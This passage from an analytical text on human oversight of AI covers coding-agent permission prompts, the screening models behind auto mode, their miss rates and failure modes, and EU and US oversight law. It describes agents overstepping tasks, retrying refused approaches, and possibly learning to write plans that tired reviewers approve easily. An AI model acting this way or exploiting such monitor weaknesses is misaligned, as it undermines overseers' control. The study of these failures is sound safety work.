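The physicians' plans were far from perfect. They ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with urinary infections. If the model recommended an anaemia test that the physician had not ordered, this counted as moving away from the physician's plan, even if the patient was anaemic. This probably made little difference, because few of the extra tests were positive. The academic reviewers found serious errors in the physicians' care in only two of the cases they reviewed, but they too were judging from notes.

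A bigger gap is that no second physician examined the same patients. Two competent physicians might often choose different drugs, as intensive-care doctors do when treating sepsis. The finding that 81% of unassisted plans contained a drug the physician had not prescribed is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens. Some recommendations that moved a plan "further away" may have been acceptable alternatives, in which case the true *h* and *f* could be quite different.

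The patients also had more complex cases than these health workers usually treat. Outside the study, the health worker would have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of cases. The model might help more with routine cases, or those cases might leave less to improve. Sautmann and colleagues add that the health workers were better trained than average and knew that nobody would carry out their plans. Health workers whose decisions have no consequences may check advice less carefully, and they face no pressure from patients who want a particular drug.

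The most obvious limit is the model, a September 2024 version of o1-mini. This small model was already dated when the paper came out and is far behind current ones. Even with the physician's description of the patient, it made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. A stronger model might do much better with the same notes, but it would still lack any information the health worker had failed to ask for or record.

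In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable given how this model performed at these two clinics, but the study is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform.

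## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a computer. Before certain actions, the agent stops and shows the programmer a permission prompt. Each prompt is a recommendation, and refusing it is an override. The health workers in Nigeria received about four recommendations per patient, whereas a programmer may have to answer hundreds in a day. Most prompts are for something harmless, such as running a project's tests, but a few are for commands that could delete a database or publish a password.

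### The choices at a prompt

Anthropic's documentation describes the answers available when Claude Code asks to run a command. Programmers can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

| Choice | What happens next | What the person sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs | A new prompt next time |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs | No prompts for matching commands in the same project, even in later sessions |
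| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs | Few prompts, because a second model screens the agent's actions |
| No | The command does not run; the agent stops, or carries on if the person typed a reason | A new prompt if the agent proposes the command again |
| Interrupt | The agent stops | Whatever follows from the person's new instructions |

Choosing "Don't ask again" also approves commands that the person has not seen, so its risk depends on how many commands it covers. A rule that allows only the test command is narrow, but a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain commands. Many of these rules were about as broad as the Python one.

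If a programmer refuses a command because the whole approach is wrong, the agent may still try the same approach with a different command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let people reject an approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may be tired of answering.

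### How often people approve and interrupt

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates cover only the prompts that people still see, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

People change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

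Anthropic explains the rise by saying that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise could have other causes. If an agent never pauses for approval, users can stop it only by interrupting it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or they may have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day.

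Not every interruption is an override. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information in 32% of cases. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, but the difference was not significant. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace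 in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

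### What the approval rate leaves out

A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the proposals are good or that people are not reading them. Someone who refuses only dangerous commands has the same approval rate as someone who refuses the same number at random, and override rates have the same limitation.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests they pay more attention to plans. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes.

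Even an attentive person may not be able to judge a command from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents.

To tell whether people approve commands because the proposals are good or because they aren't paying attention, a developer needs reference answers for a large random sample of both approved and refused commands. Records of reading time would also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether people take longer over more complex actions, since someone who doesn't is probably not reading closely.

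Planted errors measure the correct-override rate *h* directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, so *h* was 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like the alert fatigue seen in hospital prescribing.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so *h* may be higher in real use. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the position of the command at random, part of the fall could be because the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the mistaken-override rate *f* is unknown.

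### Having a model screen the actions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by asking people for approval less often and having a second model check most of the risky actions. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the company's documentation.

In auto mode, the software immediately allows most actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Nearly everything else goes to the screening model. This model has a list of things to block, such as irreversible deletions, and checks whether the action fits the user's request. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action.

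The screening has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding whether to block it. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

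OpenAI's system for Codex works similarly. The agent acts freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second model reviews its requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent performed 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and requested permission for the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

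For most actions, the second model then determines what runs, without human approval. The person can still interrupt the agent or inspect its work afterwards.

### How well the screening works

Both companies tested their screening models on a mixture of real and invented actions:

| Company | Test cases | Needless stops | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% | – |
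| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | – | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | 0.9% | – |
| OpenAI | Invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | – | 9.7% |

Anthropic's second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone would have needlessly stopped 8.5% of the employees' actions but missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones.

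The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it is quite uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and to choose what information the model receives, so they were not really a held-out evaluation set.

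OpenAI's 0.9% figure has a different weakness. Trębacz and colleagues compared the model's decisions with requests that users had approved, which treats the users' approval as the reference answer. If some users approved dangerous requests without reading them, the model was right to stop those requests.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's shared history.

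AmPermBench, an outside test, targeted this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and needlessly stopped 22 of the other 111 (20%). Ordinary requests are presumably clearer, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, but it does show how much the miss rate depends on the cases in the evaluation set. Both this test and Anthropic's 52 cases involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than the current default screening model.

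In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 of these commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Adding their review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Careful reviewers might add much more. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

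Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode. If people choose manual approval when they work on important systems, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would have more serious accidents even if both modes were equally safe.

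### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent can combine actions in too many ways for developers to test them all in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. That person must keep track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, usually while trying to finish their own work. The agent produces information faster than anyone can read it, and the person begins approving actions without thinking.

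In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same happens to people who hand their work to agents.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as evidence of success and train on them, an agent could learn to produce plans that tired people approve easily, such as short, confident summaries that leave out complications. People would then give each approval even less thought.

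Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for fatigue than for their other claims. The planted-command study fits the claim that attention drops during a session, but it did not measure lasting loss of skill. Their evidence for that loss comes mostly from research into other kinds of work and from people's own accounts. In interviews with 17 experienced developers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found people treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky, but busy developers might do it even if their skills were intact. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

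Their proposed remedies include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors, scheduling breaks, and regularly doing the work without AI. They acknowledge that monitoring how people review an agent is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

The main counter-argument is that people judge badly because agents ask them too often about things that don't matter. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to step in when necessary, and that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Developers seem to want selective prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when its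 instructions were ambiguous.

Screening could greatly increase the share of prompts that concern a real danger. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A person asked to approve every action would see one dangerous action per 1,000 prompts. A screening model with Anthropic's error rates would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. If the software referred all of these to the person, about one prompt in six would concern a dangerous action. The other two dangerous actions would run without a prompt.

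*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

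The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

This is evidence against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. It is weaker evidence about screening, because the rules selected prompts by category, not by how likely the action was to be wrong. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The group that approved each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because more than a third of the actions were excessive. That would fit the view that people stay alert when errors are common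 among the prompts they see, but the tasks and participants differed too much for a firm comparison.

Mitchell and colleagues accept part of the counter-argument. They describe expert attention as scarce and recommend saving it for decisions that need human judgement. But if they are right about skill, screening creates a new problem. Someone who answers three prompts in 10,000 actions will be less tired than someone who answers 720, but will also have less practice and know less about what the agent has been doing. An organisation could find out which effect is larger by planting harmless test commands among the prompts that still reach people and tracking *h* over several months.

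## The European Union's rules on human oversight and testing

In the cases so far, organisations mostly chose how to test a system and who could override it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make testing and human override compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", which uses it. If a hospital buys dosing software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

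### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

The law uses two annexes to define high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses of AI. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit as examples. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it has a safety role and the product needs an outside assessment. Software that recommends drug doses would usually be in this group. Zara's pricing software and ordinary coding agents fall under neither annex.

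A provider can argue that an Annex III system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the Act.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

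A provider that sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer could apparently start using an old model in 2029 and have none of the duties described below. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

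### The provider's duties

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

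The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite failing, algorithm aversion. It therefore addresses a low correct-override rate *h* but not a high mistaken-override rate *f*, although mistaken overrides can cancel out the benefit of review.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum. If each reviewer independently rejects 60% of wrong matches, together they reject 84%, because a wrong match gets through only if both miss it. They reject fewer if the same lookalike fools both. But if each reviewer also independently rejects 10% of right matches, together they reject 19% of them.

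Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which the deployer will use the system and the people there. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* explains. This is close to a held-out evaluation set. The Act uses "validation data" to mean data used partly for tuning, a usage that IMDRF advises medical-device makers to avoid.

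Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering metric after seeing the results. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of test cases. A provider could declare the same accuracy after testing 300 cases or 30,000, though the estimate from 300 would be much less precise.

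### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure any input data it controls are suitable, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

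A weaker duty to support staff's knowledge of AI already applies to nearly all AI systems. Until July 2026, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough. Under the amended rule, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer can therefore comply with the Act today even if the person checking a recommendation doesn't know how to check it.

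### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and recommends whom to interview, but a recruiter makes the decision. The software is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list and scoring applicants is a form of profiling.

The provider has to test the tool on applications like those it will receive in use. Choosing the reference answers is the difficult part. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, asks whether a good employee is one who sells the most or one who is never late. If poorer employees live further from work and arrive late more often, a tool trained to predict punctuality will put them at a disadvantage.

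Past hiring decisions may also be poor reference answers. In the 1980s a British medical school trained a program on its earlier admissions decisions, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. Testing the program on a held-out set of the school's old decisions would not have exposed the bias, because those decisions contained it too. Article 10 requires providers to look for such bias, but they still choose what the tool should predict.

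The employer has to appoint suitable recruiters and tell applicants that it is using the system. If current employees can apply, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. National law may require more, since the Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Now suppose two employers use the tool, and it is right about 90% of applicants. The recruiter can only invite or reject, so every correct override ends in the right action:

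| | *h* | *f* | Override rate | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 0% | 900 |
| Employer A | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 942 |
| Employer B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 820 |

Employer B's recruiters do no better than overriding at random, and their review makes the decisions worse. Both employers could still have trained their recruiters, given them authority and kept the logs. Employer B might even look more careful in the logs, because its recruiters override more often.

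The rules don't explicitly require the provider or the employer to measure *h* or *f*. The employer would also struggle to measure them from its own records, because the selective-labels problem applies to rejected applicants too. But it could mix in invented applications with deliberately wrong scores, which would not affect any real applicant. If recruiters rejected 60 of 100 of these wrong recommendations, the 95% interval for *h* would run from about 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to tell the two employers apart.

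### Whether anyone must show that overseers reject bad recommendations

The Act arguably already requires such a test. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14. If oversight that misses most errors isn't effective, a provider would need to know how many errors overseers miss.

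The argument is reasonable, but a provider has a good reply, because Article 14 describes effective oversight mostly by what the design must enable people to do. A working override button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias arguably meet that description even if nobody presses the button. No article names *h* or a similar measure, and the accuracy figure in the instructions describes the system's performance, not the team's.

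Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider has the explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias depends partly on workload and other conditions that the deployer controls. They suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers accountable. That would be an improvement, because the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of the bias does not ensure good performance.

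Checking compliance is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on real overseers. Checklists take few resources but may not show that oversight works. Experiments take more resources, and their results depend on the setting. For example, a provider that tests its ranking tool with experienced recruiters in a quiet room learns little about how an overworked manager who fills one post a year would oversee it.

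Standards may eventually settle the question. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A draft on human oversight, listed by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN's table of contents includes a clause of less than a page called "Testing for automation bias". The clause's title doesn't show whether providers would have to measure how often people follow wrong output, or what result would be good enough. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same document, the draft is meant primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do little to make employers test their own recruiters.

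Neither a draft standard nor the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is binding. So as of December 2026, no one has an explicit duty under the Act to show that overseers reject bad recommendations. After December 2027, a regulator could try to derive such a duty from the word "effectively", but the outcome would be uncertain.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

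Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

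The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a warning that such people may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it. Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

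The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

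The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

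The same reasoning could apply to the applicant-ranking tool. If recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score may itself count as the decision. If they never open applications below the top 50, the decision about the applicant in 300th place is solely automated on almost any reading.

How strongly people draw on a score is an empirical question, and the Court set no threshold. A high rate of agreement with the score isn't enough to show that people draw on it strongly, because they might have made most of the same decisions without it, as in Dane County.

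Article 22 also doesn't require that human involvement improve decisions. Employer B's recruiters override one recommendation in ten, more or less at random, and could cite those overrides as evidence that they don't simply follow the score.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms and government, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some stressed that staff could override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

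On this view, oversight rules can do more harm than good. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm gets something wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who failed to override it rather than on the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. The AI Act requires part of this, since providers must test high-risk systems before release, but it doesn't clearly require evidence about the overseers.

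The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has since raised similar doubts. Its TechDispatch (2025) lists "flawed assumptions" about human oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment and that systems will hand unusual cases over to people.

One reply is that a person may be there for reasons other than catching errors, such as to take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the people affected with dignity (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023). A rejected applicant, for example, might value a conversation with a recruiter even if the recruiter rarely changes the result. *Humans in the Loop* argues that lawmakers should specify which role they want the person to play. This reply weakens Green's case against having people involved, but not the case against relying on them to catch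 errors. It may even strengthen the worry about blame, because a person who is there to take responsibility may have little control over the outcome.

Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepting that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux argues for institutions that don't depend on trusting them, using measures such as group decisions and limited terms for overseers. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal, but someone would still have to test whether such designs raise *h*.

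Another objection is that Green's proposal could protect bad human decisions. If an agency needs strong evidence to introduce an algorithm but none to continue without one, it may keep a worse process. No one had required the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm to prove their accuracy first. A fairer rule would compare the proposed team of person and algorithm with current practice.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too general, since measured values of *h* vary widely with the people and the task. But that variation supports the demand for evidence, because an agency can't assume its own staff will be near the top of the range.

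### Human review in US state laws

Several American states have passed laws with narrower duties, which differ mainly in when the person has to act. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, would let people appeal an adverse decision about, for example, a job or a loan, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature has since postponed the law and debated replacing it. An appeal helps only people who know about it and use it, but it gives the reviewer a specific complaint to examine.

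California requires a person to act earlier in some health-insurance cases. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, though an AI tool can inform that decision.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more specific than the word "solely" in Article 22. But like the European rules, it describes what the reviewer must know and do without setting how many wrong recommendations the reviewer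 must catch.
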